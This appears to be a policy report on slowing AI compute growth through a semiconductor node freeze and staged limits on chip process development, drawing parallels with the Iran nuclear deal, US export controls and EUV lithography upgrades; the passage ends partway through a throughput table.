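Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 models of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs up to 2025. Among the fastest models of each year, speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 69 percent a year from 2007, and speed per watt grew by 55 percent a year. If new nodes improve speed per watt by 13 to 15 percent a year, they would account for about 30 percent of its growth, measured in doublings. If node gains stopped and everything else continued, growth in speed per watt would fall to about 36 percent a year. This is only a rough guide, because it compares expected gains from future nodes with past growth that came partly from older nodes, whose gains were often larger.

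Shorter number formats have made GPUs much faster. Early GPUs stored each number in 32 bits, but AI models can work with less precision, and circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and faster. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, in 2017. In one clock cycle, the first version could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third, using 64 multiply-and-add operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores raised speed roughly tenfold, which is more than three of the fourteen or so doublings between 2007 and 2025.

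Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a lower growth rate of 36 percent a year for 16-bit performance. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and count the gains from tensor cores and special number formats separately. Rahman attributes the 36 percent to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design, without dividing it among them. Epoch AI elsewhere puts growth in raw operations per second at only about 20 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply growth of about 62 percent a year for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, with tensor cores included. Comparing the two lower rates with this one, manufacturing could account for at most 40 to 60 percent of the progress, counted in doublings, and probably less, because the lower rates also include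 gains from better design.

Nvidia has also made large gains without moving to a new node. The H100 of 2022 and the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025 both use processes from TSMC's 5 nm family. The B300 joins two large dies and does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 2.3 times as many as the H100. But it draws up to 1,100 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so it does about 45 percent more operations per joule, roughly the gain TSMC promises from a full node.

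The difference is larger with numbers stored in fewer bits. The B300 can do 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a format that the H100's tensor cores do not support. To compare chips that use different formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. By that measure, the B300 is 3.5 times as fast as the H100.

Faster arithmetic helps only if data arrive in time. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a simple model to estimate how much a better process helps when the memory stays the same. If a program spends a share b of its time moving data to and from memory, c on arithmetic and l on steps dominated by delay, and those parts become s_b, s_c and s_l times faster, then

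overall speedup = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l).

*Defying Moore* estimates that a 3 nm die holds 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry as a 12 nm die of the same size and runs it 2.17 times as fast, which makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast overall. A typical large language model spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on memory and 10 percent on delays. If memory is no faster and the delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, the model runs only 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039) = 2.9 times as fast. Between 7 nm and 3 nm, the model's speedup is 1.45 times.

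Those estimates understate the benefit of a better process when memory improves too. If memory also became twice as fast, the same formula would give a speedup of 4.7, compared with 1.15 from doubling memory speed alone. The new process would then contribute a factor of about 4.1 instead of 2.9. Memory bandwidth in Nvidia's leading GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, so the two improvements have happened at the same time. A freeze on new nodes would also reduce the benefit of faster memory.

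The article also describes an accelerator called Galileo, built on a 12 nm process, that would move data around the chip more efficiently. In a simulation, it ran AI models 1.4 times as fast as an H100 and trained them 1.1 times as fast, though the H100 was faster at training one of the language models tested. Galileo's designers could also use a newer process if they had one. Even so, the simulation suggests that better design could make up for much of the gap between 12 nm and 5 nm.

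The survey *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also concludes that new processes alone cannot meet the demand for AI computing. It cites packaging, fast memory, tensor cores and shorter number formats as other important sources of progress.

More chips and longer training have added even more computing than better chips have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown roughly fourfold each year. Each chip's speed improved by 36 to 62 percent a year, which accounts for between a fifth and a third of the doublings. Companies achieved most of the rest by using more chips for longer. Keeping the chips busier added only about 10 percent a year in the training runs for which Epoch AI had data.

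### What a node freeze would leave untouched

The table compares the main sources of growth in AI computing and shows what would happen to each if governments allowed production on N2, 18A and SF2 to continue but stopped all work on later nodes.

| Source of growth | Recent or expected rate | During a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Better processes, in work per joule | 13–15% a year | stops once designers have moved to the newest permitted node |
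| Leading Nvidia GPUs, in 16-bit work per joule | 55% a year, including process gains | slows, perhaps to about 36% |
| Memory bandwidth of those GPUs | 30% a year | continues |
| Computing used to train AI models | fourfold a year | continues, slightly more slowly |
| Algorithms, in computing needed for the same result | threefold reduction a year | continues |

The freeze would not affect AI accelerators at first. In 2025, most of them were still made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, according to Scher and colleagues. Designers could move to 3 nm and then to 2 nm without breaking the rule. Phone chips usually adopt a new process first, so the freeze would affect phones before most AI chips.

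Fast memory would be largely unaffected too. For the next generation of memory stacks, TSMC planned to make the logic dies at the base on its N12 and N3 processes, both older than N2. Companies could also join more dies in each package, improve yields and build more fabs. Companies behind the frontier, such as SMIC, could keep catching up.

### Making up the difference with more chips

A company that cannot get better chips can buy more of the old ones, which would not cost much more for a buyer with plenty of money and electricity. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or $31,000 each. An H100 that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $490 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting that power use by 30 percent would save about $150 a year on a $31,000 chip.

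Recent nodes have not made transistors much cheaper. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost per transistor fell by only 4 percent between 5 nm and 3 nm, because wafers became more expensive as transistors shrank. Using more old chips instead of fewer new ones would therefore cost about the same per transistor.

Wafers and power connections are harder to increase than spending. To match three nodes of progress with chips of the same size and power, fabs would have to process more than twice as many wafers. If electricity were the limiting factor, data centres could need up to 2.9 times as much. New fabs and power stations take years to build, and other governments can see them.

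The delay from a freeze depends on how fast computing grows from other sources. If computing grows fourfold a year, a company makes up a factor of 2.9 in nine or ten months. If governments also stop the number of chips from growing, so that growth comes only from better design at 36 percent a year, making up the same factor takes about three and a half years. A freeze would therefore work much better with the production cap in Article VI. Without the cap, it would be like an Iran deal that restricted the IR-6 but let Iran install any number of IR-1s.

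Adding the draft treaty's limit on chip design would extend the delay, because better designs would no longer make up for the missing nodes. But design research needs only engineers, software and ordinary computers until a company wants to make the chip, so governments would find it harder to monitor than process development.

### Algorithms that need less computing

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI models with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how long the required computing takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At a threefold reduction a year, which is within that range, one year of better algorithms would offset the 2.9-fold loss from three missing nodes.

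Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined whether limits on computing would slow this research. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much computing each took to develop. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be tested without a full training run.

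Barnett's method has weaknesses that bias its estimates in different directions. The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true requirements were higher. But researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully. The computing used per innovation has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year, so caps that would not have affected past work might affect future work.

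Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a reason to think that slower hardware would slow algorithms too. They use a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training computing C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A, and new algorithms come from experiments that use computing E:

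Y = F(A × C), with the growth rate of A proportional to the growth rate of E.

Training and experiments use the same supply of chips. If growth in that supply halves, growth in both C and A halves, and so does growth in the time horizon. The authors checked part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with the same algorithms. As predicted, time horizon rose with training computing at a fairly steady rate on a logarithmic scale, though the authors do not consider this decisive evidence.

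Even if Whitfill and colleagues are right, a node freeze alone would do little. It would remove about a tenth of the growth in computing, counted in doublings, so the time horizon would double in just under eight months instead of seven. The effect would be larger if the number of chips were growing more slowly. The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. It would fail if AI systems became good enough at research to find better algorithms without much more computing. In Gan's scenario, for example, the best AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the best AI at the start, using the same amount of computing.

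To address this objection, the draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting either computing or algorithms alone would let AI improve through the other.

### Progress stored up during a freeze

If a rule holds back one ingredient of progress while another keeps growing, lifting the rule may cause a sudden jump. Writers on AI call this stored potential an overhang. Gan gives a precise version for a pause in AI development during which computing keeps growing. If an AI company's computing K grows at a rate G, and the company would normally use a share x of it for research on more capable AI, then starting τ months late lets it follow the original path with a smaller share:

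x·e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x × K(u) at every stage u of the path.

In Gan's scenario, computing quadruples in a year. A company that would have used half its computing for this research can start a year late and follow the same path with an eighth of its computing. Gan treats this as an advantage because the rest can go to safety research. But if the company went back to using half, it would have four times as much research computing as on the original path. Since Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing, the company would progress twice as fast.

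This gives governments that want to pause AI development a reason to slow the growth in computing as well, since that would make the jump after the pause smaller. A node freeze would reduce the jump only slightly, because most of the growth comes from making more chips.

A freeze on chip research could also create its own overhang. Engineers who could still simulate new processes and test single transistors might accumulate ideas for several nodes, much as Iran could design new centrifuges while it waited for permission to build them. A chipmaker might then skip a node or two once the freeze ended.

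Making the new process manufacturable would still take years of test wafers and early production. Customers would then replace their existing accelerators over several years, so the world's computing capacity would rise more gradually than the quality of the newest chip.

The size of the jump would depend mostly on how much development the rule had allowed. If it banned only volume production, a company could finish a process, store the designs and start selling as soon as the ban ended, limited mainly by its equipment and yields. Iran was in a similar position with its stored IR-2m centrifuges, which only needed to be installed. If the rule had stopped work before the company made complete test wafers, the company would have ideas but no working process, and its first product would still be years away.

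## A staged limit on developing a new logic process

A logic process is used to make processors rather than memory chips. Governments could hold back a new logic process at any stage from the first simulation to volume production, and paragraphs 32 to 43 of the Iran deal's Annex I offer a pattern for limits at several of those stages. They named the permitted centrifuges, left modelling unrestricted, capped the size of each test and barred Iran from keeping the uranium enriched in tests. No published proposal applies this pattern to chip processes, so the scheme below is this report's own, and its caps and dates are illustrative.

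Most existing proposals start at chip production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to check that they keep chip output below a maximum or make only authorised designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every AI chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, but leaves open which research to ban. One of these is to take new chips apart and see whether they have improved.

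### The rules, stage by stage

The table applies to any process that is not on the permitted list. Its caps cover only full-flow wafers, which go through every step.

| Stage | Permitted work | Full-flow wafers a month | Earliest start | Iranian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | Modelling, single transistors, experiments on a few steps | 0 | any time | Computer modelling |
| Small tests | Memory arrays and test structures | 100 | on approval | Single IR-6s, then about 10 |
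| Intermediate tests | The same, plus small blocks of logic | 300 | 2 years after approval | About 20 IR-6s |
| Product trials | Complete product designs | 1,000 | 4 years after approval | Up to 30 IR-6s |
| Volume production | Any product that other limits allow | no test cap | 6 years after approval | Full cascades |

Rapidus plans to go from its first working transistors to volume production in a little over two years. The scheme would add three or four years to a schedule that short.

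The permitted list would start with the processes in volume production on the day the limits took effect. As of December 2026, those are N2, 18A, SF2 and everything older. Because a node name does not define a process, each entry would need agreed measurements, much as the parties to the Iran deal agreed on definitions of eight centrifuge models. A chip process is harder to define than a centrifuge because engineers keep changing it to improve yield. The list could allow for these changes with a tolerance, such as a transistor density up to 5 percent above the listed value.

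The tolerance would always have to be measured from the original process. If each new version became the reference for the next, four gains of 5 percent would compound to about 22 percent (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), slightly more than the density gain TSMC claims for A14 over N2.

Similar processes should share one wafer cap. Iran's tests of the IR-4 with uranium probably taught its engineers about the nearly identical IR-2m, and some chip processes are even more alike. TSMC's A13, for example, saves only about 6 percent of area compared with A14. If each had its own cap, TSMC could run twice as many wafers and apply most of the results to both.

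A company would need approval before making its first full-flow wafer, one that goes through every manufacturing step, because earlier work leaves little for inspectors to find and overlaps with university research. It could try to avoid this requirement by making the transistors on one wafer and the upper wiring on another. To prevent this, the scheme could require approval for any wafer that combines transistors of the new process with more than three layers of wiring. Three layers are enough to measure small circuits but far too few to connect a large processor. US export law already uses a similar test. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempts technology for certain chips if they have three or fewer metal layers and use processes of 130 nm or older.

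To get approval, the company would present the process to a body like the Iran deal's Joint Commission. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. TSMC would then need the consent of the governments that support Intel and SMIC, and presenting the process in full could reveal its plans to competitors. The company could instead submit target measurements, dates and wafer counts, and keep the settings for each step secret. Taiwan's legal status is another difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear inspection, where Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

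The wafer cap should count wafers when they enter the fab. If a wafer takes three months to finish, a fab that starts 1,000 a month has about 3,000 in progress, and the parties could argue over which figure the cap applies to. The parties to the Iran deal had a similar argument about the IR-6, when Iran had 33 machines installed and was running ten.

A cap would mostly slow the study of rare faults. Investigating a fault that ruins one large die in 2,000 takes about 1,000 wafers, which means ten months at 100 wafers a month or one month at 1,000. A single experiment would take no longer, and engineers could study some questions through experiments on only a few process steps, which the cap would not cover. Negotiators would also struggle to set the cap because companies publish almost no wafer counts for development, and a cap chosen today might be too high to slow anyone. A year of confidential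 declarations before the limits began would give the parties data for setting it.

The date for product designs would have to apply to the chipmaker's own products as well as its customers'. Intel and Samsung design processors, so a rule that covered only customers would favour them over TSMC. The date would also have to apply to process design kits. If the kits stayed unrestricted, chip designers could have accelerators fully designed by the day product trials opened. Scher suggests that foundries and the makers of chip-design software could restrict their tools to organisations doing permitted work.

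A limit that began now would apply to A14 and 14A partway through their development. Negotiators of the Iran deal faced the same problem with two cascades of 164 advanced machines, which the deal required Iran to remove and store. The 2024 US rule is more lenient. It allows companies to continue existing collaborations in allied countries and existing foreign employees to work on future versions of the same technology. A similar exemption for A14 might also cover A13, due in 2029, in which case the limit would first apply to a process that no company has yet announced.

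### What test wafers could produce

Ten IR-6 centrifuges would need most of a century to make the material for one bomb, so the output of small tests was not the main worry in the Iran deal. Test wafers can yield far more usable output once a chip process works.

A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the H100's. At 1,000 wafers a month and a yield of 50 percent, product trials would produce

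1,000 × 63 × 0.5 = 31,500 working dies a month.

These figures are illustrative. If each die became an accelerator as fast as an H100, one wafer would supply about 31 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty lets anyone hold up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, with no more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory in total. A single test wafer could therefore exceed the computing limit once someone added memory and packaging.

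Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for one training run, which is why Scher and colleagues consider small unmonitored groups of chips tolerable. The accelerators from one test wafer would need two years, while those from a month of product trials would need about 18 hours.

A die on the new process would also be faster than an H100. If each of the three steps from the 5 nm family to A14 multiplied performance by 1.3, the gain estimated earlier for a chip of fixed size and power, one die would equal about 2.2 H100s. Eight working dies would then exceed the draft's limit.

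Yield matters more than the number of wafers. The table uses the same yield formula as before, with a die area of 8 square centimetres.

| Full-flow wafers a month | Fatal defects per cm² (D) | Yield of the large die | Working large dies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | one in nine million | effectively none |
| 300 | 0.5 | 1.8% | about 350 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20% | about 12,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 50% | 31,500 |

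At two defects per square centimetre, about what TSMC's July 2026 results for A14 memory arrays suggest, a fab running 100 wafers a month for a century would produce about one working die of this size on average, so no rule against accumulation would be necessary. But by the time product trials opened, the same process could supply a large data centre within months.

Smaller dies would become useful much sooner. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of large dies yields about one that works. The same wafer could hold around 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, and the roughly 390 that worked would have the combined area of 48 large dies. Joining so many small dies reduces speed and uses more power, and each die needs extra circuits to connect it to its neighbours. Even so, anyone with good packaging could easily get around a limit on the size of test dies.

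A party that left the agreement could also gain more than the test output, because it could move the process into a production fab. Much of the equipment for N2 would also work for its successor. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a fab running 10,000 wafers a month would make about 11,500 working large dies a month. A government that needed chips quickly would find that supply useful, even though the yield would be terrible for a business. To prevent this, a scheme would have to hold companies at the small-test stage, well before large dies reach a decent yield.

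### Making the test dies useless

Iran's engineers could undo the enrichment after each test by mixing the enriched and depleted streams back together, without losing any data. A finished wafer can't be reversed in this way, because its circuits are both the experiment and the product. Any rule that makes the circuits useless must therefore either limit what engineers can test or require the circuits to be destroyed afterwards.

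The simplest remedy is to allow only test structures and memory arrays. This would hinder engineers little during small tests, since their full-flow wafers carry mostly those anyway. It would restrict them later, because rows of identical memory cells do not show how irregular logic behaves, or whether the power supply holds up when a large part of a processor switches at once.

Developers could answer some of those questions by testing small blocks of logic. A test die could carry, for example, one of the 144 processor blocks on an H100. The rule would also have to forbid fast links to other dies and connections to fast memory, or a company could assemble the blocks into a larger processor. In US law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* already counts the transistors on every advanced logic die in the final package, so splitting a processor into several dies does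 not lower the total.

The closest physical counterpart to Iran's welded pipes would be an unfinished wafer. A fab could stop before adding the last layers of wiring, so that engineers could probe small circuits but nobody could connect a whole processor. Completing the wafer would mean returning it to a fab, which is much harder than cutting and refitting a pipe. But the engineers would learn nothing about the missing layers, which chipmakers also have to prove before production.

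A rule that dies must be destroyed after measurement would allow almost any test. It would depend on accurate records, because the number of wafers that enter the fab has to equal the number in progress, destroyed or broken. If 1 percent of 1,000 wafers a month went unaccounted for, the missing ten would hold 315 working dies at 50 percent yield, almost 20 times the draft's limit. Some dies also have to be kept longer, because ageing tests take months and customers want samples to test with their own software. A quota of whole dies could cover both needs, but only seven packaged samples, at 2.2 H100-equivalents each, would fit under the draft's limit. Any more would have to stay in a monitored building.

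A ban on packaging test dies would target the next step. An accelerator die is of little use for AI without fast memory. Giving 31,500 dies the H100's 80 gigabytes each would take 2.5 million gigabytes, and the few companies that make such memory would be very likely to notice an order that large. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that TSMC dominates the packaging used in frontier accelerators and that no other company offers it at comparable scale or yield. TSMC's dominance helps against diversion by outsiders, but it helps less against TSMC itself or a government able to give TSMC orders.

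A packaging ban would also let dies pile up unless they were destroyed. A year of product trials at these rates would leave 378,000 working dies on 12,000 wafers, which fit into 480 standard carriers. A party could start packaging them the day it left the agreement. Iran's stored IR-2m centrifuges gave it a similar head start. A chip agreement could prevent this by requiring parties to destroy dies from the start and allowing only the small quota of packaged samples.

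### Development and production in existing law

Any staged limit needs a legal line between developing a process and producing with it, and US export rules have one. *Definitions of Terms* defines development as everything before "serial production", including prototypes and pilot production, and defines production as all production stages, from product engineering to quality assurance. Most of the proposed scheme would count as development under these definitions. Risk production is harder to classify because it makes real products with an unfinished process. Experiments to improve yield are harder still, because they are development work on wafers that the fab will sell.

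Most US controls cover development and production alike, so the distinction between them usually doesn't matter. It does matter in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which require a licence to send US items for chip development or production to a facility that produces advanced chips in China or certain other countries. The Bureau normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned facilities and approves them for facilities owned by US or allied companies.

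Read literally, that wording excludes a building used only to develop advanced chips, even if it runs pilot production, which counts as development. Other US controls on equipment would still apply there. A limit aimed at new processes would instead have to start with the pilot line. The definitions also treat a facility as a building or outdoor area, so the wording would cover research done in the same building as production but might not cover research in a separate fab.

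The same rule covers any logic chip of the 16/14 nm class or below, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. It defines the size class by a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, which avoids relying on companies' own names for their processes. The tests for memory are more exact, and one covers chips with memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres. A definition of the next logic node could use similar measurements, but would need more than one.

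These controls have not kept China from making advanced chips. The phone processor that SMIC was making for Huawei at the end of 2025 was well within the US definition, though it was at least five years behind TSMC and Samsung in density. The licence rule probably contributed to that gap, but so did the controls that kept SMIC from buying EUV machines, and the outcome alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

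The Bureau's 2024 rule on gate-all-around transistors, the type used in N2 and 18A, is the control closest to a limit on process research. It requires a licence to share technology for developing or producing chips with these transistors, whatever the name of the node. The rule explicitly covers process recipes, which are the conditions and settings for a particular manufacturing step. It excludes chip designs, design software, most process design kits, and the work of maintaining and qualifying machines. The Bureau presumes it will approve licences for close allies and refuse them for China, and it decides other applications case by case.

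Companies using the exemption for existing work must report each year what they shared. The rule also applies within companies, because US law treats giving controlled technology to some foreign employees as an export. When an employee from China or another listed country leaves, the company must report the departure within 30 days.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's main lobby group, complained in *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024) that parts of this control were unclear. The control covers technology for a "wafer production facility", which the rule does not define. The association asked for a definition based on how many wafers a facility makes in a given period. It was concerned about compliance costs, but wafers per period is also the natural unit for a staged limit, and a sensible threshold would exempt small university laboratories.

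It is hard to tell whether the 2024 rule has slowed anyone. Intel and TSMC both brought gate-all-around processes into volume production after it took effect. The Bureau intended this, since it wanted to protect American leadership. SMIC has no known process of this class, but it also has no EUV machines. The Bureau noted that chipmakers already guard this information closely, so the rule may mainly have reinforced secrecy they wanted anyway.

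A staged limit could also borrow from US export controls, which often apply only to "required" technology, meaning the part responsible for taking a product past the controlled level. *Definitions of Terms* gives the example of a product controlled at 400 megahertz and above. If technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes the product to 400 or more, only D and E are required. Applied to chips, this rule would leave unrestricted all the steps that N2 and A14 share. But a new node gets its improvement from many small changes made together, and companies and inspectors could keep disagreeing about which of them counted as required.

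Taiwan limits where its chipmakers may use their newest processes. Under its rule, TSMC's fabs abroad have had to stay at least one generation behind the newest process at home, and in late 2025 officials described a stricter gap of two. TSMC may still develop any process it likes in Taiwan, so the rule delays the spread of a process but not its development. The rule's effect also depends on what officials count as a generation. Under the two-generation gap, if A14 is the newest process and A16 counts as a generation, N2 is two behind and may go abroad. But A16 is more or less N2P with backside power, and if officials don't count it as a separate generation, N2 is only one behind and has to stay in Taiwan.

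### What civilian researchers and companies would keep and lose

University groups would lose the least. They could still simulate processes, make single transistors, test new materials and order chips on any listed process. US export rules define basic scientific research as work not aimed mainly at a specific practical goal, and that definition would exempt much of what these groups do. The draft treaty could be much harsher than the staged scheme, which would permit work on a new process up to the first full-flow wafer. If the treaty's research division classed that work as prohibited, governments would have to stop people from teaching, publishing or funding it.

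Rules written for industry also affect public laboratories. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, has had to explain to its staff how the 2024 rule affects foreign colleagues and partners in allied countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that American chip companies cannot fill their technical jobs without foreign staff. The association has an interest in loose rules, but a shortage of engineers would also hurt work unrelated to AI.

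The scheme would most affect shared pilot lines such as imec's and Albany's, because much of their purpose is to run complete wafers on processes that nobody yet sells. They could continue under the caps, but several companies often work on the same line. If each company had its own allowance of 100 wafers a month, five of them could pool their results and benefit from 500. The cap would therefore have to apply to each process rather than to each company.

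The US regulation on *joint research*, from the programme that subsidises chip factories, would be a poor model for a staged limit. It covers work by two or more parties but excludes research that a company does entirely with its own staff and affiliates, which is how TSMC and Intel do most of their process development. The regulation also exempts engineering on an existing product's manufacturing process when a customer needs that work to use a foundry. A staged limit could borrow this exemption to protect ordinary work on listed processes.

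Most car and medical chips use processes many generations old, so the limit would barely affect their makers. But chips for automated driving and for processing medical images use much newer processes, and they would have to stay on N2 or its equivalents. The draft treaty's exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology apply only to its limits on training AI models.

Phone makers would lose the most among civilian users. They usually adopt a new node first, and A14's lower power use would allow longer battery life or thinner phones.

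The obvious answer is to let chipmakers use the new node for phone chips but not for accelerators. The Iran deal had a similar exemption for centrifuges. According to the EEAS text, Iran could use up to 348 IR-1s at Fordow to separate stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry. It had to do this jointly with Russia, disconnect the cascades from the uranium supply and let inspectors in every day if they asked. The exemption covered only Iran's oldest model, so engineers learned nothing from it about better centrifuges.

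A phone exemption for the next node would let the chipmaker perfect the process the scheme was meant to hold back. A fab also has no equivalent of a centrifuge's uranium pipe that could be disconnected. The same machines can make phone processors or accelerators, depending on the mask set. Inspectors can tell today's finished chips apart, but phone processors also contain some circuits for AI arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues concede that no sharp line divides AI chips from the rest.

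Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers of phone chips a month and has brought defects down to 0.1 per square centimetre. With new masks, it could instead make about 283,000 working H100-sized dies a month. If the accelerator design already existed, the first dies would leave the fab after the time needed to make the masks plus the roughly three months a wafer normally takes. Packaging and memory would then limit how many became usable accelerators.

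## Limits on EUV machine upgrades and advanced packaging

If governments froze logic processes at N2 and its equivalents, chipmakers could still get more computing out of those processes by upgrading their EUV lithography machines or joining more dies in each package. Similarly, Iran might have made a permitted centrifuge work better or enriched uranium by another method, and the nuclear deal has a rule for each case.

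### Better machines and other methods in the Iran deal

Paragraph 55 of Annex I, in the EEAS text, required the parties to agree on how to measure the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) sets out the method and is dated two days before the limits took effect.

The IAEA would pick a cascade at random, and Iran would run it on natural uranium at its normal speed, temperature and gas flow. After nine hours of steady running, Iran would collect everything that left the cascade over the next three hours. Iran and the IAEA would weigh the enriched and depleted uranium, and each would analyse half of the samples. The weights and the shares of uranium-235 give the separative work done in those three hours. Dividing that by the number of centrifuges and scaling it up to a year gives the average annual output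 per machine in separative work units (SWU). A cascade of 164 IR-2ms at 3.7 SWU a year each would do only about 0.2 SWU during the test.

Iran would declare what counted as normal, so it could understate a machine's performance. Each set of measurements therefore included runs with 15 percent more gas and 15 percent less, which could reveal an inefficient setting but not a rotor able to spin faster than Iran had declared.

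The results mattered only in years 11 to 13, when the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s that Iran could install depended on their performance. New measurements every eight months would have detected later improvements. For the IR-1, the parties skipped the measurement and set the value at 1.0 SWU, "based on historic experience". The ten-year cap limited the number of machines, so the procedure doesn't support *Uranium*'s interpretation of paragraph 55, that a significantly better IR-1 would have broken the cap. If Iran had raised the IR-1's performance from 0.8 to 1.2 SWU, its main plant's capacity would have risen from 4,048 to 6,072 SWU a year without any extra centrifuges. Only the agreed definition of an IR-1 might have prevented this.

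Paragraph 81 limited Iran to gas centrifuges for ten years, both for separating uranium isotopes and for research on separating them. A footnote lists the excluded methods, including lasers, electromagnetic separation, chemical exchange and gaseous diffusion, and ends with "other such processes". Because the rule permitted only one method, Iran could not have escaped it by inventing a new one.

A chip agreement could use the same form for lithography by permitting only the kinds of optical machine that fabs use now. This would rule out alternatives such as nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern into a coating on the wafer, and would address the concern about a cheap way to print fine patterns without EUV machines. The rule would need exceptions, since mask makers already use electron beams to write masks. Packaging is much harder to exclude this way because every chip needs a package, and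 the leading AI accelerators already use advanced ones.

### What an EUV upgrade changes

An EUV machine fires laser pulses at droplets of tin, turning the tin into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then onto the wafer. The power of the light source, in watts, largely determines how long each exposure takes, and so the machine's throughput, which is the number of wafers it prints in an hour.

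Two other properties affect how fine a pattern the machine can print. Overlay is the error in lining up one layer with another. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the mirrors can collect and focus. The smallest distance between neighbouring lines, or pitch, that a machine can print in one exposure is

p = 2k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength and k depends on the mask, the coating and the lighting. Most EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and the newest type, called High NA, has 0.55. ASML (2026) reported in April that work with suppliers of coatings pointed to an 18-nanometre pitch for logic chips on High NA machines. With the same k, a 0.33 machine would reach 30 nanometres.

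Fabs already make finer patterns than that on 0.33 NA machines by splitting one layer between two or three masks and exposing the wafer once with each. The exposures have to line up, so overlay matters more. According to ASML, customers found that High NA could replace three masks with one and cut the number of process steps from 100 to 10. For those layers, High NA saves time and money, but a fab could print the same pattern without it.

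High NA machines do not correspond to a particular node. TSMC said in 2025 that it could make A14 without them, so banning them would not stop the largest chipmaker's next node. According to ASML (2026), Intel uses them to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors on 18A, a node whose chips are already on sale.

High NA is also awkward for AI chips in particular. A 0.33 NA machine prints an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at once, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. That is 858 square millimetres, just enough for the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. With today's masks, a High NA machine prints only half that area, so a fab would have to join two exposures to make a die as large as the H100's. Intel and ASML are working on this "stitching", but it slows production. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the planned EXE:5200C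 a throughput of 190 wafers an hour without stitching and 160 with it. Larger masks would make stitching unnecessary, but ASML's target for them is 2033, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

A rule that allowed faster printing but banned finer printing would be hard to apply, because the same upgrade often brings both. The current 0.33 model, the NXE:3800E, carries the wafer on moving tables, called stages, that ASML developed for High NA. Van Gerven reports in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that throughput rose from 160 wafers an hour on the previous model to 220, while the overlay error fell from 1.1 to 0.9 nanometres. ASML's Storms (2025) put the gains at 38 percent in productivity and 13 percent in overlay in *Industry Strategy Symposium ISS 2025 speaker abstract*.

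### How much more a fab could print

The table shows how the throughput of 0.33 NA machines has grown and how much further ASML expects it to grow. The figure of 195 wafers an hour comes from *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* (Tom's Hardware), and the long-term projection comes from *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026).

| Machine | Wafers an hour | Compared with early 2026 |
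|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 0.70 |
| NXE:3800E, first deliveries | 195 | 0.85 |
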